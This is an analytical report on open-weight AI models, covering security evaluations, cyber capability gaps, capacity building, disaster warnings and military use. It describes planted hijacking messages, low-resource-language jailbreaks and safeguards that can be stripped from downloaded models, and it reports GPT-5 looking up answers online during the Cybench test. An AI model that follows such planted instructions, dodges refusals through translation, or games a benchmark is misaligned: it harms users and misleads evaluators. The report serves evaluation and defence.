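Resistance to hijacking seems to have improved too. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks suited to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open models but less time than the closed American ones. CAISI recommends counting repeated attempts because they raise an attacker's chance of success. If each planted message has a 2 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 messages works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

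### A rival government's evaluator

CAISI is part of a government that competes with China for AI customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it, called reliance on foreign AI such as DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" when the 2025 results came out, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The choice of benchmarks can also change how far behind a model appears. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's.

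CAISI's figure is hard to dismiss as propaganda, because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results and included two whose questions are not public. A model can do well on public questions because they were in its training data. American scores have similar problems. CAISI found GPT-5 looking up answers online during Cybench. CAISI has also published findings that help Chinese companies, such as that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

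AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* partly replicated CAISI's work. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, as CAISI had found, but only the older Opus 4.5 on the longer cyber ranges. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so a replication from India, Brazil or Kenya would persuade more of the governments that have to choose a model.

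Comparisons with American open models are scarcer. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss, an American open model, beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench but lost to it on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, by 42 per cent to 51. Both trailed GPT-5, a closed model, on both tests, which suggests that being open mattered at least as much as being Chinese. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it compared Chinese models running without filters with closed American models running with their developers' filters on. Someone who downloads a Chinese model would get it without such filters, but the same is true of a downloaded American model. CAISI's publications list at NIST, its parent agency, includes assessments devoted to Chinese open models but none devoted to an American one.

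CAISI's recent reports no longer cover political bias, though a ministry that plans to put a Chinese model in schools would want results on bias more than a hacking score. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked about its lack of a permanent head and noted that one director had lost the job after four days (Khanna, 2026).

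### The gap and the head start

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Others apply the same idea to different tests.

| Measured by | What | When | Gap |
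|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall ability, Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, average of the best open models | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
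| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The best estimates for late 2026 therefore put open models about three months behind overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note written for the research group Epoch AI before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. That model matched Claude Mythos 5, which implies a gap of about five months. The estimates also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, though neither it nor the model it was compared with had changed. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

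AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. As long as only closed models can find a certain kind of flaw, software makers can use them to find and fix such flaws in their own software before criminals can download an equally good tool.

A poor country benefits from a software fix only when somebody there installs it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January, the software maker publishes a fix in March, and an open model of equal skill appears in July. A ministry that updates its computers in May is protected by then, but one that updates in November has four months in which anyone with the open model might find the same flaw.

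Publishing a fix can shorten the safe period, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In the example above, the slower ministry could be exposed from March, for eight months instead of four. Helping it install updates promptly may therefore protect it more than giving it access to a better model.

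Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to update a national health service's systems. A computer emergency-response team in a poor country benefits from the wait only if it is one of the partners or they share their findings with it.

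A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider how dangerous open models are. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing the internet. Disclosures alone cannot show how dangerous open models are, because they also come from defenders looking for flaws.

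### Moonshot's attempt to remove the danger

A developer can try to make a model worse at cyberattacks instead of delaying its release. Moonshot noticed that Kimi kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept ordinary programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

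Moonshot then used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux to test the effect. A version that kept the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

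The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it erased only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). An attacker with unlimited attempts will hardly notice the difference. The result suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which no developer will remove from a model it wants people to use.

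Moonshot argues that the release does not raise the upper limit of attack capability, because closed models remain ahead, and that defenders can use the model to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's own figures support part of this argument, since they score a DeepSeek model that attackers could already download slightly higher. AISI's December test gives outside evidence that the released model is strong, but it cannot confirm how much cutting the material achieved, because outsiders do not have the version that kept it.

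### Biology and the 153 novices

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested and less often than other Chinese models. Finding out whether such answers help anyone do laboratory work would require a separate test with people in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, against almost 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment is stronger evidence than any question-and-answer test because it measured how well people did practical laboratory work.

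The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices also used models from mid-2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the overall score of a closed model from September 2026, so the best free download is now more than a year ahead of the models in the trial. People with laboratory training might gain more than novices from either the older or the newer models. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring this kind of uplift.

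The finding also matters for disease surveillance, which some hope AI will strengthen. If mid-2025 models gave beginners little help with laboratory work, they probably gave little help to an inexperienced technician in a provincial clinic trying to identify an outbreak.

### Safeguards in other languages

GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated purpose. Kimi K3 did not refuse such work in the joint test either. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to what determined attackers can do. They matter more for ordinary users, such as a teenager asking a school's chatbot about self-harm, and those users may not write in English.

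For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, and with under 1 per cent in English. That model is long out of date, and developers have since trained on more languages. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an international network of government institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, with over 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of safeguards still varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. An automatic test can therefore miss unsafe answers.

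Political bias also varies by language, but in a different pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Spanish result is somewhat reassuring for governments in Latin America. A government in East Africa would need to test the model in Swahili, because the English and Arabic scores don't predict how it would answer in that language.

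### From the laboratory to a ministry

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most advanced data-centre chips. Few ministries in poor countries have these, and the strongest models need many of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding the model takes at least 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three of these chips. A ministry with less hardware will use a smaller and weaker model, so the published scores overstate what the ministry can do.

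A criminal group can rent chips in another country and use the strongest free model to attack the same ministry. The ministry could also rent chips, if its rules let patient or tax records leave the building and its internet connection is good enough. *An Open Door*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. Prices are less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with comparable closed models. But low prices help attackers as well as defenders, and a defender still has to pay someone to act on what the model finds.

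Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that countries build their own capacity to evaluate and audit AI systems before adopting them. A small team could do useful work without repeating CAISI's programme. It could plant harmless hijacking messages in the local language in a test mailbox, check whether the model gives safe answers to the questions citizens actually ask, and time how long its staff need to confirm and repair the flaws the model reports.

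## Does capacity building improve security?

A ministry that can test an AI model also needs people who can act on the results. Donors try to help through training, equipment and advice, known as capacity building. This improves security only if every step works: the donor provides a course or a machine, staff gain a skill, their institution changes how it operates, and attacks or disasters then do less damage. Suppose 40 officials attend a course on handling cyberattacks and 30 master the material. A year later, 15 of those 30 are still in their jobs, and 6 of the 15 have permission to disconnect an infected computer. The donor can truthfully report that it trained 40 people, but only 6 can use the training to limit an attack.

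Most of the evidence is about cybersecurity programmes that don't involve AI. It is a reasonable guide to AI training because both kinds of programme depend on the same ministries, police forces and budgets.

### Where evaluations stop

Many donors count only the help they deliver. *Key Insights*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that one project gave training, fellowships and tools to 32 of the least developed countries and six small island states. *GLACY-e*, a European Union page on one of its cybercrime programmes, lists a course taken by 40 Kenyan officers and prosecutors, but also new procedures that Sierra Leone drafted for electronic evidence and an Interpol operation in which police seized 41 servers and arrested 32 suspects. Arrests measure security more directly than course attendance does, but they do not show whether victims lost less money afterwards.

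Britain spent £4.5 million in 2023–24 on a programme that trained police, judges and school leavers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and supported joint operations across Africa. In its *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)*, the foreign ministry (FCDO) gave all eleven outputs a score of 4 but rated progress towards the intended outcomes only amber. The reviewers asked for clearer indicators and for monitoring until at least March 2026. One intended outcome combined better infrastructure protection with more "likeminded" partners on cybersecurity, although a programme could achieve either without the other.

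Another British programme judged its outcomes by "change stories", or examples of improvement. The UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)* explains that a single story was enough for an outcome to be rated amber or amber-green. A story can show that improvement is possible, but not how often it happens or whether it would have happened without the programme.

*Global Cybercrime* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported a similar gap. The State Department had not comprehensively evaluated US efforts to help other countries fight cybercrime. The department finished an evaluation in June 2025, covering projects active between 2019 and 2023. It found significant progress on three of four goals, including the adoption of cybercrime laws and participation in treaties. Arrests, seizures, prosecutions and convictions rose in some priority countries. These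 results are changes in institutions, the third step in the chain. More arrests can mean better policing, more crime or both, and GAO's summary of the evaluation gives no figures for attacks or losses.

Recipients have the same difficulty. A study of Malawi, *Cybersecurity capacity building*, found no government institution that used evaluation methods designed for capacity building. At a conference in Accra in November 2023, practitioners promised to improve measurement. In *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (GCSCC, 2024), Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and its partners proposed starting with common categories of programme, explanations of how each should work, comparable data and guidance on methods. *A Tale of Two Conferences* (Sheriff, 2025) still described evaluation in the field as "nascent".

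The Oxford project supports a working group of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The forum began in the Netherlands in 2015, with the United States as a founding member, to share knowledge and find money for projects. It has more than 60 members, according to MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the forum, as "contrary to the interests of the United States", a phrase quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US To Leave Global Forum on Cyber Expertise*.

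*America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, reports that the administration considered such bodies duplicative and inefficient, and calls for a substitute. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* is more critical of the withdrawal. Both the benefit of membership and the harm from leaving are hard to estimate without evidence of how much the forum's work reduced attacks.

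### Comparing countries

Creese, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity capacity-building*, also compared 73 nations to see whether those with more cybersecurity capacity do better. According to the working-paper version, *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, they scored each country from 1 ("start-up") to 5 ("dynamic") on policy, culture, education, law and technology. In 42 countries, reviewers held about ten group discussions with officials, companies and other specialists. The other 31, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, answered questionnaires. The average score was 1.67, and 58 countries scored below 2.

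The researchers then estimated an equation of this form for each outcome:

outcome = a + b × capacity + c × wealth + d × share of people online + e × number of internet users.

The coefficient b is the expected difference between two countries that are one stage apart in capacity but alike in the other three respects.

| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one more stage of capacity | Statistically significant? |
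|---|---|---|---|
| Computers reporting malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower | No |
| Unlicensed software | 40 | 18 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Individuals' use of digital technology (index from 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Business use (same scale) | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government use (same scale) | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |
| Citizens' voice and freedom | 73 | 0.56 standard deviations higher | Yes |

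Malware is the only outcome here that directly measures attacks, and its result is too imprecise to show whether capacity reduces them. In the average country, 23 per cent of computers reported malware, and the plausible effect ranges from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The data also come only from computers running Microsoft's security products. Unlicensed software is relevant because it may miss security updates, but greater internet use can give attackers more targets. Creese and colleagues conclude that capacity brings better experiences for users. Their internet use figures support this better than their malware figures.

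Wealth complicates all six comparisons. Richer countries can afford licensed software, newer computers and more specialists, and wealth alone accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in capacity scores. The equation adjusts for income, but not for a competent civil service, which could improve both capacity and outcomes. Causation may also run the other way, since a government whose citizens already bank and shop online has more reason to invest in security. The data on technology use end in 2016, but the reviews continued until 2020, so in countries reviewed after 2016 the outcomes were measured before the capacity that supposedly produced them.

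The World Bank study *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) deals with part of this problem by comparing industries within the same country. This removes much of the influence of a country's general wealth, which affects all its industries. The study found that industries more exposed to cyberattacks grew faster in countries with stronger commitments to cybersecurity, such as a cybercrime law or a national response team. However, a country with good cyber laws may also have good telephone networks, which particularly help industries that work online. The study also measured growth, so it cannot show whether attacks became rarer or less damaging.

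National scores can hide risks within households. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) examines reports produced with the Oxford method on countries ranging from Bhutan and the Gambia to Britain and Switzerland. None of the reports broke down its findings by household role or by who made household decisions. A country could therefore move up a stage while a family sharing one phone remained just as exposed to fraud.

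### When better monitoring looks like failure

A successful programme can increase the number of recorded attacks if victims or investigators report a larger share of them. Suppose a country has 100 incidents and 30 per cent are reported, for an official count of 30. After training, incidents fall to 80 but reporting rises to 60 per cent. The official count therefore rises by 60 per cent, to 48, although incidents have fallen by 20 per cent.

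The share of cyber incidents that go unreported is probably large. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos 2024) estimates it at over 40 per cent worldwide. To avoid relying on governments and security companies, the World Bank team collected incidents from news articles in 98 languages. But a country with a freer press, or a law requiring companies to disclose breaches, will still appear to suffer more attacks. The book also says that a developing country could raise income per person by 1.5 per cent by cutting its major disclosed incidents from about 50 to 7. Vergara Cobos and colleagues warn that the link they estimate between incidents and national income is only a correlation. A country could also lower its disclosed total by concealing attacks.

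Evaluators need measures that do not depend on victims reporting attacks. They can test how quickly staff notice a harmless simulated attack, or check from outside whether government computers have the latest security fixes.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Installing fixes became more urgent in 2026, when AI tools contributed to a surge in newly found software flaws. Suppose 60 fixes a month apply to a ministry's systems, but its staff can test and install only 40. The backlog grows by 20 a month. If a donor supplies an AI scanner that finds ten more flaws a month, the backlog grows by 30 a month. If the donor helps the ministry automate updates and raise its capacity to 70 fixes a month, the staff can keep up even with the scanner's extra findings.

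Some flaws are more dangerous than others, so a small team can improve security a lot by installing the most urgent fixes first. But attackers can also use published fixes. In the Firefox experiment, a free model turned them into working attacks. A useful measure of capacity is therefore how many days it takes to install an urgent fix after its release. To install fixes faster, a ministry may need spare computers for testing updates, permission to interrupt a service, or money to replace software that its maker no longer repairs.

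### Disaster warnings

Weather warnings are easier to assess because rain gauges show whether a storm arrived and death records show some of the harm. MAZU (Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal) is the Chinese system that Djibouti received. *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (Feng and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, describes a chain from observation through AI forecasting to public warnings.

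The pledge to let 30 countries use MAZU within five years is ambiguous. China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* reports that more than 40 national weather agencies were already using MAZU's cloud platform by June 2026, but only seven countries had heavily customised versions. Two of those versions went to Jordan and Sri Lanka, according to Zhao's (2026) *Upgraded MAZU to enhance forecasting*. China has to add 23 countries if the pledge refers to customised versions, but it met the target before announcing it if access to the platform is enough.

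The developers' performance figures are encouraging but incomplete. Cao Yuan, who heads a Shanghai centre for AI in meteorology, said that the models behind the urban version give an average of over four hours' warning of severe storms. According to the article, published by the Fujian provincial government (2026), the system also correctly forecast rain over Kampala and winds on Lake Victoria. Evaluators need to know how many storms were missed and how many warnings were false alarms, which a list of successes doesn't show. For example, if a system issues 20 storm warnings, 8 storms follow and 2 more arrive without warning, it has caught 80 per cent of the storms, but 60 per cent of its warnings were false alarms.

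Google DeepMind made its AI weather model, GraphCast, openly available in 2023, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has published the weights of its own model, AIFS. Both forecast for the whole world on a grid of roughly 30 kilometres, which divides Djibouti into about 26 squares, compared with about 2,600 on MAZU's planned 3-kilometre grid. The finer grid could help locate a storm over one part of Djibouti City, but its forecasts could still be wrong.

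Outside researchers can run the open models on past storms and publish the errors. Djibouti's weather service could test MAZU just as openly by storing every forecast and comparing it, along with forecasts from the open models and whatever system it used before, against rainfall readings. Djibouti could keep using the open models after a dispute with a provider, but MAZU supplies more of what a small weather service lacks, including equipment and software for preparing warnings.

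An accurate forecast saves lives only if people hear the warning and can act on it. Suppose a flood would kill ten people without a warning. If the warning reaches 60 per cent of those in danger, half of them act on it and acting reduces their risk by 80 per cent, it prevents

10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

deaths on average. Reaching 90 per cent of people would raise this to 3.6 without any improvement in the forecast. Sirens, local radio and shelters may therefore deserve money before a finer grid does.

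The UN's disaster-reduction and weather agencies reported in 2024 that countries with limited or moderate warning coverage had nearly six times the disaster death rate of countries with substantial or comprehensive coverage. This makes a large benefit from warnings plausible, but they don't explain the whole difference, because countries with good coverage are often richer and have stronger buildings, better roads and more hospitals. The comparison is also limited because governments assess their own coverage, and one catastrophic storm can change a small country's death rate for years. Comparing deaths from similar storms before and after a new warning system began would be a fairer test.

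### Shared capacity for AI safety

Developing countries have had some part in testing AI models. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. The network has since run the ten-language tests that found uneven safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, software for building and running such tests, but users still have to write realistic questions in local languages.

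Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration on 26 October 2025 to create a regional network called ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to pool expertise, guide policy and promote good practice, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In May 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in a speech that the network would start late that year (ASEAN, 2026). Although CADE's headline refers to a launch, the declaration was a decision to build the network, and tests came later in the plan.

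Kao suggested in the same speech that the network could support cooperation with China through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The tests could show whether models comply with local rules and help the two sides develop a common approach. The sandboxes would be useful if officials could publish bad results and reject unsafe models, whoever made them. If they mainly helped companies enter the market, a large number of completed tests would be weak evidence of safety. Evaluators should record how often a test led a ministry to change, delay or refuse to buy a system, and whether users reported fewer harmful answers afterwards.

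### A feasible trial

Donors could learn much more from training they already intend to provide if they chose the order of countries by lottery, since few can train every country at once. Suppose 24 national incident-response teams ask for the same course. Twelve, chosen at random, take it in the first year, and the other twelve take it in the second, so no country misses out. The waiting teams form the comparison group, and the lottery makes it unlikely that the first group is systematically richer or more motivated.

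The main outcome would be the number of days government agencies take to install urgent security fixes. With each government's permission, independent evaluators would check the same list of internet-facing systems every month, starting six months before the first course. Because the evaluators would collect the data themselves, a trained team would not appear worse for reporting more attacks. They would also run harmless simulated intrusions to see how quickly each team noticed and contained them.

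Suppose the average delay falls from 40 days to 22 in the trained group and from 41 to 35 in the waiting group. The estimated effect is

(22 − 40) − (35 − 41) = −12 days.

Subtracting the waiting group's improvement removes changes that affected everyone, such as easier software updates. If the change in delay has a standard deviation of 12 days across countries, the 95 per cent range for the benefit is about 2 to 22 days. A trial of this size could detect a large improvement but might miss one of five days. Adding countries would improve precision more than adding agencies within the same 24 countries, because agencies under one government tend to improve or stagnate together.

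The same trial could test whether AI adds anything to ordinary training. A second lottery would pick half of the teams in each group. When their course began, those teams would also get an AI tool for sorting alerts and drafting repair instructions. Evaluators could then compare trained teams with and without the tool. They would need to measure mistakes as well as speed, because a team that quickly installs a faulty update can shut down a hospital's computers.

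Faster repairs do not necessarily mean fewer losses, so the evaluators should also record ransom payments, stolen money and hours of interrupted public services. Serious attacks may, however, be too rare for a clear difference to appear across 24 countries within a year. The evaluators should also monitor neighbouring countries outside the trial, in case criminals shift their attacks there.

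## Military use and military training

Armed forces can use many of the resources that donors give to civilian ministries. A wind forecast for Lake Victoria that helps fishing crews can also help a pilot plan a raid, and a model that summarises clinic reports can also summarise intercepted messages. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres called the possible spread of civilian AI into military use "a growing cause for concern". Assessing whether a gift improves security therefore requires checking whether it reaches an army. Some governments also want donors to train armies in the responsible use of AI, but it is unclear whether this training would make conflict less dangerous.

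### From a research paper to the battlefield

An army can experiment with a model, buy a product built on it, use it in an office or use it in combat. Press reports often don't distinguish between these, although a research paper is poor evidence that an army has bought a product, and a purchase is poor evidence that it has used the product in war.

ChatBIT, the best-known case, is a research project. Six Chinese researchers adapted Llama 2 13B, which the American company Meta had published, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of their three institutions belong to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues, but their paper did not specify the chatbot's exact purpose, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts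 Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Neither report shows that a military unit received ChatBIT.

Meta's terms prohibited military use. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that such terms are hard to enforce once a model is public. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American defence companies more than Chinese military researchers, because Meta could sue the companies.

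In 2025, about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations mentioned the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters. The tenders are evidence of attempted purchases but do not show that anything was delivered. The projects Reuters described included robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish that all the products existed (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes a dispute inside the PLA, where some powerful institutions support using DeepSeek and others doubt its value.

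Reports of actual use are more modest. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, cites a newspaper report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models for non-combat tasks while it studied possible combat roles.

AI has reached the battlefield by other routes. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). But Maven is a military product that the Pentagon pays for, so its use is weak evidence about the effects of free civilian AI.

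There is much less evidence about armed groups and the armies of developing countries. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that armed groups were already using AI to plan, carry out and supply their operations. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) gives no group, model or incident. His warning is credible, but it does not show whether the groups used downloaded models, ordinary paid accounts or something else.

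| Case | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, built on Llama | Research paper | Military-linked researchers adapted an open model |
| DeepSeek in PLA tenders | About a dozen tenders in 2025 | Military buyers wanted products using the models |
| DeepSeek in non-combat roles | Newspaper report | Reported use away from combat |
| Maven in Iran | Published account of the airstrikes | Battlefield use of a military system |
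| AI in armed groups | Statement by UNIDIR's head | Reported use; type of model unknown |

### How common is it, and would it have happened anyway?

A dozen tenders mentioning DeepSeek would be half of the PLA's AI tenders that year if it issued 24, but only 1 per cent if it issued 1,200. In a more thorough count, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 0.5 per cent of the records. Even a count on that scale misses secret contracts and soldiers who download free models.

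The cases are concentrated in China partly because researchers look there more. The PLA publishes many of its tenders, and American analysts have strong reasons to read them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years. Fewer people have searched the records of armies in Africa or Latin America, so the shortage of known cases there does not show that those armies do not use open models.

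A case report also cannot show what an army would have done without the shared resource. The ChatBIT researchers had alternatives, since Chinese companies had published models of similar size by the end of 2023. The PLA could probably also have obtained DeepSeek's models if the company had kept them private, because the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to work with the armed forces. Keeping them private would have made more difference to an army whose country has no AI industry.

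Suppose 20 armies in developing countries use a free model to sort drone footage, and 15 of them would otherwise have bought similar software. The free model is then the reason that only five of the 20 have this capability. The other 15 may still have got it sooner or saved money that they could spend on weapons. To estimate these effects, researchers would need to know what each army used before the model appeared and what alternatives it could afford.

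The Emerging Technology Observatory's researchers conclude that access to advanced American computing power would help China's military develop and deploy AI for military use. That finding is about a major military power, so it doesn't show that a university computer in a poor country has a military use. A donor who hosts the compute can also refuse military users, but a company can't do so once it has published its model's weights.

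### What developing countries asked for

South Korea and the Netherlands lead a UN process on military AI, separate from the 2024 resolutions on civilian AI. The General Assembly adopted their resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists Brazil, Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and the United States among the draft's 22 sponsors. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI from design to disposal. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

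In their replies, developing countries used "capacity building" to mean very different kinds of help. Chile asked for courses and workshops for diplomats and technical officials so that countries could participate fully in the negotiations. This kind of training does not give an army new weapons. El Salvador wrote that Latin America and the Caribbean lagged behind developed countries, and that each government needed a national position before it could bargain effectively.

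Egypt wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, but also technology transfer that would preserve developing countries' right to benefit from military AI. Indonesia called peace and security "global public goods" and requested technology transfer, training and joint research. It opposed conditions that would restrict fair access to AI, and Egypt likewise rejected "discriminatory export controls". Both positions would make it hard to negotiate a bargain like the one governments struck over nuclear technology, which depends on the supplier's conditions.

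Chile wanted controls to keep dangerous military capabilities from irresponsible users without reducing access to AI for civilian purposes. Peru asked for both non-proliferation of military AI and fair access to knowledge. Open-weight models make it difficult to restrict military use while preserving civilian access, because the same downloaded model can be used for either purpose.

Governments also disagreed about the word "responsible", which most Western proposals use. Mexico warned that, without clear international law, the term should not imply acceptance of autonomous military systems. Iran called it too abstract and proposed "peaceful" instead. The choice of word affects what trainers would teach, because a course on responsible use assumes that the army will use AI.

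Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process open to all countries. In November 2025, the United States and Russia opposed the next resolution in a General Assembly committee, although the United States had been a sponsor the year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution passed and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States stayed away, and Russia rejected any binding measures. Participants discussed options from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information but reached no consensus. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the talks could lead to a single permanent forum but expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

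On 30 October 2026 the same committee approved a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue", with 171 countries in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The vote shows wide support for more talks but does not commit any country to pay for the training that developing countries requested. UNIDIR may be able to provide some of that training. Geiss said that UNIDIR's new centre on AI, peace and security had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia.

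### REAIM and the Political Declaration

Two voluntary initiatives began before the UN process. The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. They bring together governments, companies and researchers, and regional meetings have taken place in Chile, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye. The Chilean workshop in June 2024 had participants from 12 Latin American and Caribbean countries.

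The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a list of practical steps. REAIM (2026) recommends that soldiers and commanders learn a system's limits before using it in operations, and that governments review the legality of AI-enabled weapons. For developing countries, it proposes regional centres of excellence, directories of contacts and technology cooperation. The document does not specify a donor, budget or number of trainees, so nobody could later check whether the help arrived.

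The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries that endorsed it, compared with 58 that agreed to the first summit's call to action. The list includes Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal, but not the United States or China.

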